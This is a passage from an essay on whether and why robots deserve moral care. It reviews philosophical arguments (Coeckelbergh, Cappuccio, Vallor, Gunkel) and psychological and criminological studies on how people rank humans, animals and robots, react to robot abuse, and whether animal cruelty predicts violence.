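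The last argument is that people have made serious mistakes about the moral status of animals and other human beings, so anyone unsure whether a robot matters should give it at least some protection. Coeckelbergh thinks one user's doubt is enough to justify some protection at first, though others may challenge it, and that widespread agreement would justify more. He applies the same reasoning to an octopus whose experiences scientists do not yet understand.

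Calling this argument indirect is odd, because somebody who spares an octopus in case it can suffer is acting for the octopus's sake. As with Anthropic's rule, such doubt is also a much better reason for restraint than for burdensome care.

Coeckelbergh extends the four arguments to human beings. He imagines a person whom propaganda has taught to see some group as less than human. When this person meets a member of the group, he begins to feel that he owes that member something. Talk of human dignity may no longer persuade him, but the doubt might still stop him from doing harm, which makes it worth having as a last defence.

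### What dealing with robots trains in people

Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald think relationships with robots give people chances to develop virtues as well as vices. The danger they describe comes mainly from how a robot treats its owner, rather than from the owner getting used to cries of pain. They draw on social recognition theory, which holds that people's sense of who they are depends partly on how others treat them. A social robot behaves as if it recognised its owner as somebody important. It obeys, never objects and requires no respect in return, so anyone who can afford one enjoys a kind of authority without the wisdom or accountability that should go with it. Over time, the owner may come to expect the same treatment from people.

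Even an owner who always said "please" to his robot would get used to being obeyed, so this danger does not depend on cruelty. Bryson accepted robots as servants that people own. Cappuccio and colleagues suspect that being served by robots might corrupt people even more than owning human slaves, because a slave's presence should at least trouble the master. They acknowledge that there is little evidence about how such corruption develops, and their comparison with slavery is speculation.

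Cappuccio and colleagues also identify what they call a paradox. Companies encourage people to become emotionally attached to social robots while selling the robots as disposable tools. Making the robots less lifelike would weaken the conflict, but it would also make them worse companions for children, patients and old people. Encouraging owners to care more about their robots might leave the owners unable to use them for their intended work. The researchers do not claim to have a solution.

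Against those who, like Sparrow, appeal to practical wisdom, they argue that knowing a robot is a machine does not stop habits from forming, because people do not fully control their habits and wisdom itself is partly a matter of feeling. Like Flattery, they fear that suppressing sympathy for a robot may damage sympathy that people need elsewhere. Their example is a child who has to give up a robot dog because her parents can no longer afford to maintain it. They recommend handling the loss carefully, perhaps with a "funeral", so that she can learn from it as she might from the death of a pet.

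Their own example of the robot dismantler weakens this reply. He kicks lifelike machines all day and gets used to seeing them as just machines, and they excuse him because he has no social relationship with the machines. If he can do this without becoming callous, adults can sometimes learn to tell the cases apart, as supporters of the separation view believe. The child's case is more persuasive, but it gives her parents a reason to be gentle with her and gives nobody a reason to seek out a robot to be kind to.

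*Can robots make us better humans*, a later paper by Cappuccio, Sandoval and colleagues, proposes designing robots to help people develop morally. In UNSW's *To the future* (2020), Cappuccio suggests that such robots could make people more aware of their limitations and bad habits, and help them learn self-control, generosity and empathy. A robot could do some of this without being a proper object of kindness. If it told the daughter that she had interrupted her father nine times at lunch, she might become a better listener, and she would not have to thank it.

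The philosopher Shannon Vallor is more interested in what people stop doing for one another when robots do it instead. According to a review of her book *Technology and the Virtues* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she counts care among the virtues people need to live well with new technology. She warns that handing caregiving over to robots may harm people's character, and she follows the Confucian thinker Mengzi in holding that there are troubles "a good human being will not avoid."

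This worry concerns positive duties, unlike the worry about diversion. Suppose a robot washed and dressed the father just as well as his daughter does, and he did not mind. He would lose nothing, but on Vallor's view she might, because looking after him is one way she learns to care. Vallor does not conclude that people should refuse all such help, since robots might also help carers to keep going. A daughter who no longer has to lift her father at six in the morning may be better company for him later in the day. It would also be wrong to leave him waiting for a wash so that she could improve her character.

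Coeckelbergh (2020), in *How to Use Virtue Ethics for Thinking About the Moral Standing*, complains that Vallor and Sparrow pay too little attention to the social setting in which people learn virtues and vices. He wants anyone judging a person who abuses a robot to consider how the behaviour began and the wider practice it belongs to. If the daughter has started throwing the seal into a cupboard, this would mean asking how long she has been caring for her father without a night off. The answer might suggest that she needs rest more than criticism for being cruel.

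### The relational view of moral status

Sparrow's asymmetry assumes that people can know what a robot is before they decide how to treat it. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh dispute this. In *Robot rights*, Gunkel criticises philosophers who assume that a being's moral worth depends on its intrinsic properties, such as consciousness or the capacity to suffer. He thinks this leaves out how people relate to other beings. *Towards a social-relational approach* proposes dropping the requirement to know a robot's real features with certainty and relying instead on how those features appear to people within a particular relationship and the society around it.

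Some philosophers, including Coeckelbergh, doubt that a being's moral status should depend on its properties. Nobody can observe another mind directly, and philosophers still disagree about what consciousness is. People who felt sure which properties mattered have often been wrong, as Coeckelbergh thinks Kant was about dogs. He adds that when humans decide which other beings qualify for moral status, they have already placed themselves above those beings.

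The French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas shaped much of this view. He held that ethics begins when another person faces you and calls for a response, before you have worked out what that person is. He was thinking only of human beings, but Gunkel has argued for widening Levinas's category of the "other" to include robots and artificial intelligence (Coeckelbergh and Gunkel, 2026). Coeckelbergh and Gunkel largely agree about what a relational approach means, but they approach it from different theoretical perspectives.

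On this view, nobody can list the proper objects of care in advance. Such a list would have to say which properties qualify a being, but Gunkel and Coeckelbergh think a being's standing develops within relationships, partly through the language people use. When the father names the seal and asks how it slept, he helps make it something that calls for care, so the daughter cannot settle whether it does by reading the manual.

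Critics object that this leaves no way to call any care misplaced. The lonely man who turns down a week at his sister's house because his robot would be alone has a relationship with the robot, which appears to him to need company. If only the relationship determines what he owes it, he seems to have made no mistake. The same difficulty arises when care is missing. A stray dog that nobody has noticed has no relationship with anyone, yet it would be wrong to leave it in a trap.

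Coeckelbergh replies to both problems. He denies that anything goes, because experience teaches people that some ways of living are bad for them and their societies, and what they learn limits what they can reasonably agree on. He answers the case of the stray by appealing to moral imagination, arguing that people can give standing to a being if they can imagine having a relationship with it, however far away it is. He also presents his arguments for indirect standing as additions to arguments about properties, so people can accept them and still hold that a dog matters because it feels pain.

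The appeal to experience allows some criticism of the lonely man. His friends can tell him that he is cutting himself off and hurting his sister. But this criticism concerns the bad effects of his care, and it would not apply to a man who kept his robot company only on evenings when nobody wanted to see him. To tell either man that his robot does not get lonely, his friends would have to make a claim about the robot itself. Imagination does not help, since a person can imagine a relationship with almost anything, including a pet rock.

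Coeckelbergh himself seems to rely on properties in important cases. He writes that people today are sure that cats and dogs suffer, and he later helped to propose the precarity test. He also warns that companies sell robots as "friends" and "companions" to persuade customers to accept the companies' version of reality. To resist that sales pitch, a customer must be able to say that the machine is not his friend, even if it has come to feel like one.

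## Whether adults' judgements and feelings follow their beliefs

The daughter believes that her father and his dog can suffer and that the robot seal cannot. If the separation view is right, these beliefs should largely determine how she ranks and treats the three of them. Flattery, by contrast, predicts that people's reactions depend mainly on how a thing behaves. Psychologists have tested parts of this disagreement by asking people whose life they would save and by recording how people react when somebody hurts a machine.

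Most research on how people rank humans and animals involves rescues, so it concerns positive duties, which are duties to help. Research on feelings mostly concerns negative duties, which are duties not to harm, because researchers show people someone hitting a robot or ask them to hit it themselves.

### Humans and animals with equal minds

Most adults would save a human before an animal. This may be because they think humans have richer minds, or because they favour humans simply for being human. Real cases seldom separate these motives, so *Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) used invented cases that do, in six studies with 2,217 people.

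In one study, 250 Americans read about chimpanzees and mentally impaired humans who had the same mental capacities and could suffer equally. The more capable individuals of both species had some language, a basic sense of right and wrong, and feelings such as grief and guilt. The less capable ones acted mostly on instinct. Participants then said which of two individuals with a deadly disease should get the only dose of medicine. When the choice was between a more capable human and an equally capable chimpanzee, 78 per cent favoured the human. Even when the chimpanzee was the more capable of the two, 66 per cent favoured the human and 14 per cent the chimpanzee.

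Most participants who accepted that a chimpanzee's mind was equal to a human's still put the human first. Caviola and colleagues asked participants to rate each individual's mental capacities, because some might have doubted that a chimpanzee could match a human. They left out 41 people who rated the chimpanzees lower than the matching humans, but the pattern was the same with or without these people.

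Mental capacity did make some difference. In another study, 253 people imagined that scientists had enhanced some humans and chimpanzees, so that a chimpanzee could have a human-level mind or a better one. When the human had the more advanced mind, 85 per cent favoured the human. When the chimpanzee had the more advanced mind, 53 per cent favoured the human and 29 per cent favoured the chimpanzee.

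People also applied this standard unevenly. In the first of these studies, 48 per cent would save the more capable of two chimpanzees, but only 32 per cent would save the more capable of two humans. Two thirds thought it equally right to save either human. This reluctance to rank humans benefits the father, whose dementia would count against him if people ranked everyone by mental ability.

Some philosophers call preferring humans just because they are human "speciesism", and compare it to racism. But many participants in the later studies thought that members of other species should put their own kind first too. They may believe that everyone owes more to their own kind, much as the daughter owes more to her father than to the man next door. Other participants tended to think that humans are simply worth more. People who hold either belief may be judging consistently, although neither belief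 has much to do with minds.

How people act can also shape their beliefs about minds. Caviola and colleagues cite research in which people more readily denied that animals could suffer if they thought of them as food rather than as pets. This seems to ease their discomfort about eating some animals while loving others. Someone who decides what they owe to pigs by judging how much pigs feel may therefore already have lowered that judgement because they eat pork.

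These results give the separation view some support, because people who still put humans first after learning that an animal's mind equals a human's are unlikely to start treating their fathers like dogs. But the same firmness could lead them to keep treating a machine as a thing even after good evidence appeared that it could suffer.

### How children rank the same lives

In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks and Caviola (2021) compared adults with children aged five to nine in two studies of 622 people in total. They asked participants to imagine two sinking boats whose passengers could not swim. Participants could save one boat or say that they couldn't decide. In the larger study, 85 per cent of adults saved one human rather than one dog, and 8 per cent saved the dog. Among the children, 35 per cent saved the human, 28 per cent saved the dog, and the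 rest could not decide. Children cared less about pigs than about dogs, but only 57 per cent of them saved one human rather than one pig, compared with 93 per cent of adults.

When one boat held a human and the other held 100 dogs, 71 per cent of children saved the dogs, while 61 per cent of adults saved the human. More than a third of adults either saved the dogs or could not decide, so Wilks and Caviola overstate the result for dogs when they write in their summary that almost all adults chose one human over even 100 dogs or pigs.

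The children and adults gave similar ratings to how intelligent humans, dogs and pigs are and how much each can feel, yet the two groups ranked the lives very differently. The children were not just picking their favourites, since the answers followed much the same pattern when Wilks and Caviola asked, in the smaller study, what a man who always does the right thing would do.

In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) tested whether the children had cared less about species or less about intelligence. They told 152 children aged six to ten and 155 adults, in the United States and Spain, a story about a magical snowfall that had made some people and monkeys very clever and others much less clever. All of them could feel pain and emotion equally. The researchers again asked which of two sinking boats to save. They scored saving the person as −1, being unable to decide as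 0 and saving the monkey as 1.

| Person versus monkey | US adults | US children | Spanish adults | Spanish children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both clever | −0.62 | −0.14 | −0.60 | −0.18 |
| Both less clever | −0.58 | 0.03 | −0.56 | −0.22 |
| Clever person, monkey cleverer than any human | −0.20 | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.45 |

Since the person and the monkey in the top two rows differed only in species, the children must have given species less weight than the adults did. The children also tended to favour the monkey that was cleverer than any human, while most adults did not. Caviola and colleagues note that children may be more inclined than adults to treat any two options as equal. All these choices were imaginary, so they are evidence about judgement only.

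### Judging someone who pushes a robot

Children are also more generous to robots than adults are, but here their beliefs differ too. In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom told participants stories in which a boy called Matt pushes Drew to the ground or calls him a mean name. Drew was another boy, a humanlike robot or a toy bear, depending on the version. Participants answered questions about what Drew could feel, how much he was hurt and how much trouble Matt should be in, on a scale from 0 to 3.

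The 116 children in the first experiment were aged 4 to 13. On average, they thought the robot was hurt almost as much as the boy (2.40 versus 2.78) and that Matt deserved about the same punishment for attacking either.

The 156 adults who heard the same stories rated the boy 2.63 for the capacity to feel things such as fear and hunger, the robot 0.34 and the bear 0.29. Their judgements of hurt followed these beliefs closely, as they thought the boy was much more hurt (2.27) than the robot (0.76) or the bear (0.86).

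Punishment is an exception. Adults wanted Matt to get into less trouble for attacking the robot than for attacking the boy, but only by about 0.4 points, compared with about 0.9 for the bear. They thought the robot was no more hurt than the bear, so perceived suffering can't explain why they were harder on Matt for attacking the robot. Perhaps they were thinking of what a robot costs, or perhaps they saw insulting something that looks like a person as a sign of a nasty character. If either is right, they were recognising a duty regarding the robot without believing that anyone owed it anything.

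In another experiment, with 148 children aged 5 to 10, older children were more likely to deny that a robot could feel and more likely to say that it was okay to mistreat one. The separation view would predict that belief and judgement change together in this way, but the researchers could not tell whether the change in belief caused the change in judgement.

In one experiment by Reinecke and colleagues, unlike their others, participants had to give something up to be generous. The researchers gave 151 children four tokens each, which could buy a prize, and let them give some away to a boy, a robot, a toy bear or a rock. The children did not give the boy significantly more than the robot or the bear, though older children favoured the boy more clearly. Some children gave tokens even to the rock, so they may have been playing, or trying to look generous in front of the experimenter. No adults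 took part, although the experiment comes closer than the stories do to testing a positive duty. Adults who say that a robot feels nothing might still give it a token if someone were watching.

### Reason or habit

The philosopher Peter Singer has argued that reason widens the circle of beings people care about by showing them that a stranger's suffering matters as much as a friend's. If growing up worked like this, adults should be more generous than small children.

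Marshall, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *When development constricts our moral circle*, review evidence that moral concern often narrows as children grow up. They define moral concern as a sense of obligation to help or protect others, so their conclusions apply better to duties to help than to duties not to harm. In one study they describe, children heard about a child who was hungry or had fallen over. In Germany and the United States, younger children thought that a parent, a friend or a stranger who was there had to help, while older children thought that only the parent did. In Uganda, however, older children were more likely than younger ones to say that friends and strangers had to help.

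In some of this research, the children explained their answers. Younger American children tended to mention how bad the situation was, for instance that a woman might have broken her leg. Older ones said things like "everyone gets to choose what they want to do". The older children's reason is more abstract but does not seem better, and it sounds like something they had heard from adults.

Marshall and colleagues offer several explanations for the narrowing. Children may pick up the norms of the people around them. They may realise that time and money are limited, so that helping one person can mean not helping another. They may also come to understand kinship and distance better. The diversion argument depends on the second explanation, because a child who learns that her mother cannot feed everyone has a reason for the change, not just a habit of indifference to strangers copied from her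 parents. Marshall and colleagues leave open how much of the change is due to reasoning.

For animals, Wilks and Caviola think social learning is the main cause. Young children in cities know animals mostly as pets and characters in stories, and many have no idea how meat is produced. Children may learn that humans are special when they find out how people use animals. Wilks and Caviola expected children to become more like adults between the ages of five and nine. They found no such trend, so they suspect the change comes in adolescence, though they did not test any adolescents.

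None of this means that adults' ranking is mistaken. The daughter may have learned as a girl to put people before dogs because everyone she knew did so, and she may now have good arguments for it. It matters more whether she would change her judgement if the facts changed. Adults in *Humans first* did change their judgements to some extent, as the fall from 85 to 53 per cent shows, but much less than they would have if they had cared only about minds. Adults therefore seem to draw the line between humans and animals largely by habit, though reasons can move it a little.

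Habit may help less with machines than with animals. Children grow up among adults who have firm views about which animals to eat and which to cuddle. There are hardly any customs yet for treating a robot seal, so the daughter has to rely more on what she believes about it or how it makes her feel.

### Where the ranking bends

Adults do not always put humans first. In a 2013 study by Richard Topolski and colleagues, people imagined a runaway bus about to hit a pet and a person, only one of whom they could save. About 40 per cent said they would save their own pet rather than a foreign tourist, but very few would save it rather than a brother or sister. Wilks and Caviola cite this research as evidence that adults put humans before animals. On the whole it supports them, but it also suggests that many people can care more about saving their pet than saving a stranger.

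Someone who saves her dog instead of a tourist may know that the tourist's life matters more. The wording of the question may be important. Caviola and colleagues asked which individual a person *should* save "from an ethical perspective", while Topolski's participants said which they *would* save. If she told one researcher that she ought to save the tourist and another that she would save the dog, she would be admitting that she might not do what she ought, not confusing what the two are owed. On most moral theories, saving the dog would be a serious failure of a positive duty, but it would come from love for the dog rather than from a mistake about its status.

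In the larger study by Wilks and Caviola, both adults and children who regularly spent time with dogs favoured humans over dogs less strongly than their peers did. In the smaller study the differences were not statistically significant. Living with a dog might make people value dogs more, but people who already value dogs are also more likely to get one.

The number of animals at stake can also affect whether people put humans first. Spanish adults clearly preferred to save one clever person rather than one equally clever monkey, but they were close to evenly split when there were five such monkeys. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that 61 per cent of American adults would save one person rather than 100 dogs. The animals, stories and countries were different, so neither result establishes how many animal lives people value as much as one human life.

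Sari Nijssen and colleagues (2019) asked people whether they would sacrifice a human, a humanlike robot or an obviously mechanical robot to save a group of injured humans. People were more reluctant to sacrifice a robot if it looked human, and also if the story described it as having thoughts and feelings. The effect of the description is what one would expect if people's judgements follow their beliefs, because the robot in the story does have feelings. The effect of the robot's looks is a bigger problem for the separation view. If a rescue worker delayed because a machine had a face, the injured people might die.

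### Hesitating before harming a robot

A person who flinches at hitting a robot may half believe that it can feel. Or she may be sure that it cannot, but think that hitting it would wrong its owner. Or she may feel no duty at all, and dislike breaking things while a researcher watches. Her discomfort would look much the same in all these cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask what she believes about the robot, whether she thinks she ought not to hit it, and for whose sake.

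In *Daisy, Daisy, Give Me Your Answer Do!* (2007), Christoph Bartneck and colleagues measured how long people hesitated before switching off a talking robot cat. Participants played a game with the robot, and the researchers then told them to turn it off with a dial, which would erase its memory and personality. The robot begged them not to. People hesitated about three times as long if it had been clever and agreeable during the game as they did if it had been neither.

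The participants may have hesitated because they felt sorry for the robot. They may also have been reluctant to delete something useful that could not be recovered, and a robot that plays well is more useful than one that plays badly. Or they may have found a clever robot's pleading more interesting to listen to. Whatever they felt, it did not stop them from turning the dial.

In *Exploring the abuse of robots* (2008), Bartneck and Jun Hu repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment with a small robot as the victim. Milgram's participants were told to give another person what they believed were increasingly painful electric shocks. About 65 per cent of them went all the way to the highest voltage, compared with all 20 participants in the robot version, though some of the 20 felt sorry for the robot and the experimenter had to urge them on. The difference suggests that people's beliefs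 about the victim affected what they did, even when their feelings conflicted with those beliefs. Bartneck and Hu did not run the human version, so the decades between the experiments could explain part of the difference.

In a second experiment, Bartneck and Hu asked people to "kill" a small crawling robot with a hammer. People were less destructive if the robot had seemed intelligent, but again they may have been protecting something that looked expensive.

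Kate Darling, Palash Nandy and Cynthia Breazeal (2015) used much cheaper robots, toy bugs that scuttle across a table. They asked roughly 100 people to watch a bug and then hit it with a mallet, and timed each person's hesitation. Some participants first heard a story that gave their bug a name and a personality. Those who scored high on a questionnaire about how readily they feel concern for other people hesitated longer, especially if their bug had a story.

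The most sympathetic people hesitated longest, which suggests that people did not hesitate only because they disliked breaking things. The result gives some support to Flattery's claim that people have no separate set of reactions for robots. It also fits Sweeney's account, because a name and a personality turn the bug into a fictional character. However, each person hit a bug only once, so the experiment did not test whether people harden with repetition, and a moment's hesitation does not show that a person thinks she owes the bug anything.

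### Watching other people hurt robots

Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues scanned the brains of 14 people as they watched videos of someone treating a woman, a robot dinosaur or an ordinary object affectionately or violently. Affection toward the woman and toward the robot produced similar activity in regions involved in emotion. Violence produced a stronger response when the victim was the woman, which the researchers took as a sign of greater concern for her.

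The experiment suggests that knowing the dinosaur was a machine weakened people's reaction to violence without removing it. It does not show that the brain cannot tell a robot from a person. The same region can be active for many reasons, and with only 14 people, the researchers could easily have missed a difference between the two affectionate scenes. The scans also did not record what anybody believed or thought they ought to do.

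In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 201 people each watched one of three videos, all about 35 seconds long. In one, a person broke the legs off a spider-like robot one by one. In another, people kicked and pushed a two-legged robot until it fell over. In the third, people hit, shoved and taunted a humanoid robot. Viewers then reported how angry and guilty they felt, while software used their webcams to look for angry expressions.

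| Average score | Spider-like robot | Two-legged robot | Humanoid robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger viewers reported | 3.04 | 4.19 | 4.12 |
| Guilt viewers reported | 2.70 | 3.46 | 3.15 |
| Brief angry expressions | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

Viewers reported significantly more anger about the two-legged and humanoid robots than about the spider. Yang and colleagues say the same of guilt, but in their own figures the difference between the humanoid and the spider is not statistically significant by the usual standard. People who watched the humanoid robot said they were about as angry as those who watched the two-legged one, yet the software that analysed their facial expressions rarely detected anger. Either the software missed much of their anger, or some people reported the anger they thought they ought to feel.

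Yang and colleagues attribute the differences to how humanlike each robot was. But there was only one video of each robot, and the people in the videos behaved differently. Several viewers thought the spider's legs were being broken to test whether it could still walk. That explanation couldn't excuse people who laughed as they kicked a robot over. Viewers might have been just as angry if someone had laughed while pulling the spider apart.

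Of the feelings in the table, guilt comes closest to a sense of duty, because people normally feel guilty about what they should or shouldn't have done. Yang and colleagues interpret the guilt as discomfort at having watched without doing anything. The viewers could not have helped, since the videos came from the internet. The score also combined feeling guilty with feeling ashamed, and one viewer was "ashamed to be a part of the human race". That viewer was ashamed of other people, which is different from thinking that he or she had let the robot down.

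*Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by many of the same researchers, almost certainly describes the same people as the 2025 paper, so the two should count as one study. Both report on 201 people who watched videos of three such robots. In both, the average age is 43.60, there are 107 men and 93 women, and the average anger score is 3.77. The statistics on how humanlike the robots seemed are also identical. Yang and colleagues do not say that the participants are the same, and they cite the 2025 paper as previous research that agrees with their results.

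In their 2026 paper, Yang and colleagues also compared viewers who put more weight on care and fairness with those who put relatively more on loyalty, authority and purity. The only difference they report in the two groups' scores is that the first group was more willing to be physically close to the robot. The groups also explained themselves differently. People in the second group, who valued tradition more, tended to say only that the spider was a robot, while those in the first were more likely to explain why morality did not apply to it.

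Viewers' comments are more informative than their scores. One person who watched the spider lose its legs wrote, "It is morally acceptable, I still felt hurt seeing it, which I can't explain." This viewer's judgement followed their belief but their feeling did not, as supporters of the separation view would expect. Another felt bad for the spider "irrationally". More people based their judgement on the feeling when the robots were more humanlike. One thought the treatment was wrong because it "felt wrong even if it isn't human".

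Many viewers who condemned the kicking were thinking about the people who did it. Some called it a moral failing to bully something that cannot fight back, which is close to Sparrow's view. Others gave Kant's reason, and one asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" These answers show that ordinary people find the carry-over view plausible, but they are not evidence that it is true, because none of these viewers had watched what the kickers did next. The answers also suggest that someone can be upset by the abuse of a robot, and believe it is wrong, without thinking anybody owes the robot better treatment.

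### Leaving a machine out of a game

Most of this research is about harm. A study at Imperial College London concerns something closer to a positive duty, because participants could include a player whom someone else had left out. In *Humans mindlessly treat AI virtual agents as social beings*, Zhou, Porat and Van Zalk (2024) had 244 people play an online ball-throwing game with another human and an AI player. Neuroscience News' *People Empathize with Bullied AI Bots* adds that the participants were aged 18 to 62 and knew they were throwing to a virtual agent. In some games the other human threw the ball fairly, and in others never threw it to the AI player.

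When the human left the AI player out, participants tended to compensate by throwing it the ball more often, and they felt more sympathy for it. Brogan, in *Humans protect AI bots from playtime exclusion, finds Imperial study*, describes them as protecting the AI player, which is too strong a word for passing it an imaginary ball. The throws required no sacrifice, and participants may have wanted a livelier game. Zhou and colleagues think that participants were automatically following the social rule that everyone should get a turn. Younger people were less likely to follow it with the AI player, perhaps because they are more used to software or less strict about turns in general. The researchers did not test these explanations directly, because they relied on earlier experiments for their comparison with people who saw a human left out.

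In earlier experiments, people who saw one human exclude another usually thought worse of the excluder. Zhou and colleagues found that participants did not think worse of the human who excluded the AI player. If they had believed that the AI player was owed a turn, they would have had a reason to blame the person who excluded it. They seem to have felt sorry for it and helped it a little without thinking that anyone had wronged it.

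The adults who read about Matt did want him to get into trouble for attacking a robot. Being left out of a game is a much smaller matter than being pushed over, so the two results may not conflict. They are also what we would expect if most people shared Sparrow's intuition that it is bad to be cruel to a machine but no great fault to be less than kind to one. To test this, researchers could ask the same people to judge both someone who kicks the robot seal and someone who ignores its cry.

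## Whether cruelty to animals or violence in games leads to harming people

Both sides in the argument about robots borrow from older research into how people behave after real or pretended cruelty. People who believe that such cruelty carries over into how we treat humans usually cite studies of animal abuse and crime. Their opponents, including Sweeney, prefer to cite games and sport, because so many people enjoy these without attacking anybody. Nearly all of this research concerns the negative duty not to hurt people.

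### Graduation or a common cause

Criminologists call the idea behind Hogarth's prints the graduation hypothesis. It holds that people who hurt animals move on to hurting humans, and that hurting animals makes them more likely to do so. *Animal Cruelty and Neighborhood Conditions* (2020) describes a version in which young offenders try out violence on animals, become skilled at it and numb to it, and then hurt people.

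The rival idea, deviance generalisation, holds that cruelty to animals tends to occur in the same people as other bad behaviour, such as theft, drug use and fighting. The usual explanation is that one underlying trait, such as callousness or poor self-control, causes all of it. *The relationship between animal cruelty in children and adolescent and interpersonal violence* (Longobardi and Badenes-Ribera, 2019) quotes a definition that also allows one kind of deviance to lead to another, so the two ideas overlap. They still make different predictions. If graduation is right, cruelty to animals should come first and predict violence better than it predicts other crimes.

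In a 1999 study, Arnold Arluke, Jack Levin and colleagues tested both predictions. They compared the criminal records of 153 people with a record of animal abuse and 153 matched neighbours who had none. The abuse cases came from the files of the MSPCA, a Massachusetts animal protection society that prosecutes cruelty. MSPCA's *About the Link* reports that 70 per cent of the abusers had also been involved in other crimes. They were five times more likely than their neighbours to commit violence against people, four times more likely to commit property crimes and three times more likely to commit drunken or disorderly offences. Their cruelty to animals was no more likely to come before a violent offence than after it.

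The finding about order is weaker than it looks because court records show only when someone was caught. A man first prosecuted at thirty for beating his dog may have tormented cats at nine. The range of offences is better evidence against the idea that people graduate from hurting animals to hurting humans. The abusers also committed more drug offences than their neighbours, and it is hard to see how kicking a dog would lead anyone to take drugs.

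In 2013, the psychologist Glenn Walters pooled the results of earlier studies to test the second prediction. Across 14 studies, violent offenders were more likely than non-violent ones to have been cruel to animals. That seems to favour graduation, but the studies had not accounted for other differences between the two groups. In a second, smaller set of studies, cruelty to animals was linked as closely to non-violent crime as to violent crime, at least among men.

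This counts against the idea that people rehearse violence on animals. It is less of a problem for Kant, who thought that cruelty makes a person hard in his dealings with others generally. If cruelty to animals hardened people, we would expect those who are cruel to animals to be more likely to commit theft and fraud as well as assault. We would expect the same if some people were callous from the start, so we cannot use the result to decide between Kant and his critics.

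Studies that follow people over time provide somewhat better evidence. Walters (2013), in *Testing the direct, indirect, and moderated effects of childhood animal cruelty*, used data on 1,336 young offenders interviewed in 11 waves. Those who had been cruel to animals went on to offend more, but cruelty predicted violence and crimes for money equally well. Part of the link ran through hostility and callousness toward other people, as Kant would have expected, although the hostility may have come before the cruelty. Everyone in the sample was already in serious trouble with the law, so the results are weak evidence about an ordinary adult who starts treating an animal badly.

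### What the reviews of animal abuse add

Longobardi and Badenes-Ribera reviewed 32 studies from 1995 to 2017 and concluded that the studies support both hypotheses. Childhood cruelty tended to occur alongside bullying and delinquency, and *repeated* cruelty predicted violence in adulthood. Repetition may also explain some disagreements among older studies. In a 1987 review of 15 studies, only the five that looked for repeated violence found a link between childhood cruelty and later violence.

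The finding about repeated cruelty fits the view that cruelty can become a habit, because habits form through repetition. But a child who repeatedly hurts animals probably also has a stronger taste for it than a child who does so once.

The review's evidence is also weaker than its count of 32 studies suggests. Eighteen of the studies used prison inmates, nearly all in the United States, and 27 either measured people at a single point in time or asked them to recall their past. Six papers drew on the same 180 prisoners and four others on the same 261. A man imprisoned for murder may be more willing than a burglar to admit that he once drowned a cat, or more eager to shock the interviewer. *Animal Cruelty and Neighborhood Conditions* concludes that research with larger datasets has not supported graduation from animal cruelty to violence against people. The question remains open, and Walters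 (2024), in *The animal cruelty-delinquency relationship*, still lists graduation among several competing explanations.

Campaigners have become more careful too. The Animal Legal Defense Fund says in *Animal Cruelty's Link to Other Forms of Violence* (2024) that, despite popular belief, abusers do not always start with animals and then move on to people. It still treats cruelty to an animal as a warning that others in the household may be in danger. A social worker who finds a beaten dog has good reason to ask about the children, whether the beating made the owner more violent or only revealed that he was violent.

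Animal neglect is accompanied by other crimes less often than deliberate cruelty is. American University's *New Research Identifies Key Differences Between Intentional Animal Abuse and Neglect* (2022) describes a study by Lynn Addington and Mary Lou Randour that separated violent acts, such as beating or killing an animal, from failures to care for one. Another offence accompanied 20 per cent of the intentional cruelty crimes and 3 per cent of the neglect incidents, so most cases of either kind involved no other recorded offence. People may neglect an animal because they are ill, poor or overwhelmed, none of which implies that they would hurt anyone. Failing in the positive duty to care for an animal therefore seems to be a much weaker sign of danger to people than breaking the negative duty not to harm it, although an owner who neglects a dog might also neglect a parent in ways the police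 would not record as an offence.

### People who kill animals for a living

Slaughterhouse workers are a better test than animal abusers of whether adults can keep what they do in one setting from affecting how they behave elsewhere. Most abusers have already done something they know others condemn. Slaughterhouse workers kill animals lawfully and for wages, at a workplace they leave after each shift, to produce meat that their neighbours eat. If they became more violent at home, it would be harder to blame a vicious character.

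In *The Jungle*, his novel about the Chicago stockyards, Upton Sinclair wrote that men who crack animals' heads all day "seem to get into the habit" and practise on their friends and families. Fitzgerald, Kalof and Dietz (2009), in *Slaughterhouses and Increased Crime Rates*, tested this idea with figures from 581 rural American counties between 1994 and 2002. A slaughterhouse can also bring a town a rush of newcomers and badly paid, dangerous jobs, so they allowed for unemployment, poverty, migration and the number of young men. They also looked at five other industries with some of the same drawbacks, including iron forging and industrial laundries.

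Counties had more arrests when they had more slaughterhouse workers, and none of the other industries had a similar effect. The difference was modest: in Fitzgerald and colleagues' model, an average slaughterhouse with 175 workers raised an index of arrests by about 3 per cent, from 69.3 to 71.6. That index covers forgery and possession of stolen property as well as rape and assault, and it is unclear why killing cattle would lead to forgery.

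The results for particular crimes are hard to reconcile. Arrests for violent crime rose with slaughterhouse employment from 1994 to 1997, by about 4 per cent for an average plant, but this effect disappeared over the full nine years. Over that longer period, arrests for rape and other sex offences rose, while *reports* of rape fell. Fitzgerald and colleagues suspect that the effect on violent crime disappeared because the official category began to include very small slaughterhouses in 1998. But they measured employment by the number of workers, and the average per county barely changed that year, from 63 to 65. Their county figures also cannot show whether the offenders were slaughterhouse workers or other people in a town that was changing fast.

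An earlier study, *Measuring the Impact of Meat Packing and Processing Facilities* (Artz, Orazem and Otto, 2005), compared 858 rural Midwestern counties with and without meat plants during the 1990s. Crime grew no faster where the industry grew, and this was also true for meatpacking alone. The National Pork Producers Council paid for part of the research, which is a reason for some caution. But the paper also shows how alarming stories about meatpacking towns can mislead. In Louisa County, Iowa, violent crime rose by 56 per cent in the 1980s, but it rose by 49 per cent across the state. In seven counties that lost their packing plants, it rose by an average of 168 per cent.

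The strongest study of cause and effect comes from Colombia, where a 2007 sanitary reform closed more than 400 slaughterhouses at different times. *Slaughterhouse Closures and Reduced Crime Rates* (2025) uses these closures as a natural experiment. The authorities were acting on hygiene, so crime in a town is unlikely to have caused its slaughterhouse to close. Assaults and thefts fell and stayed down in places where every slaughterhouse closed.

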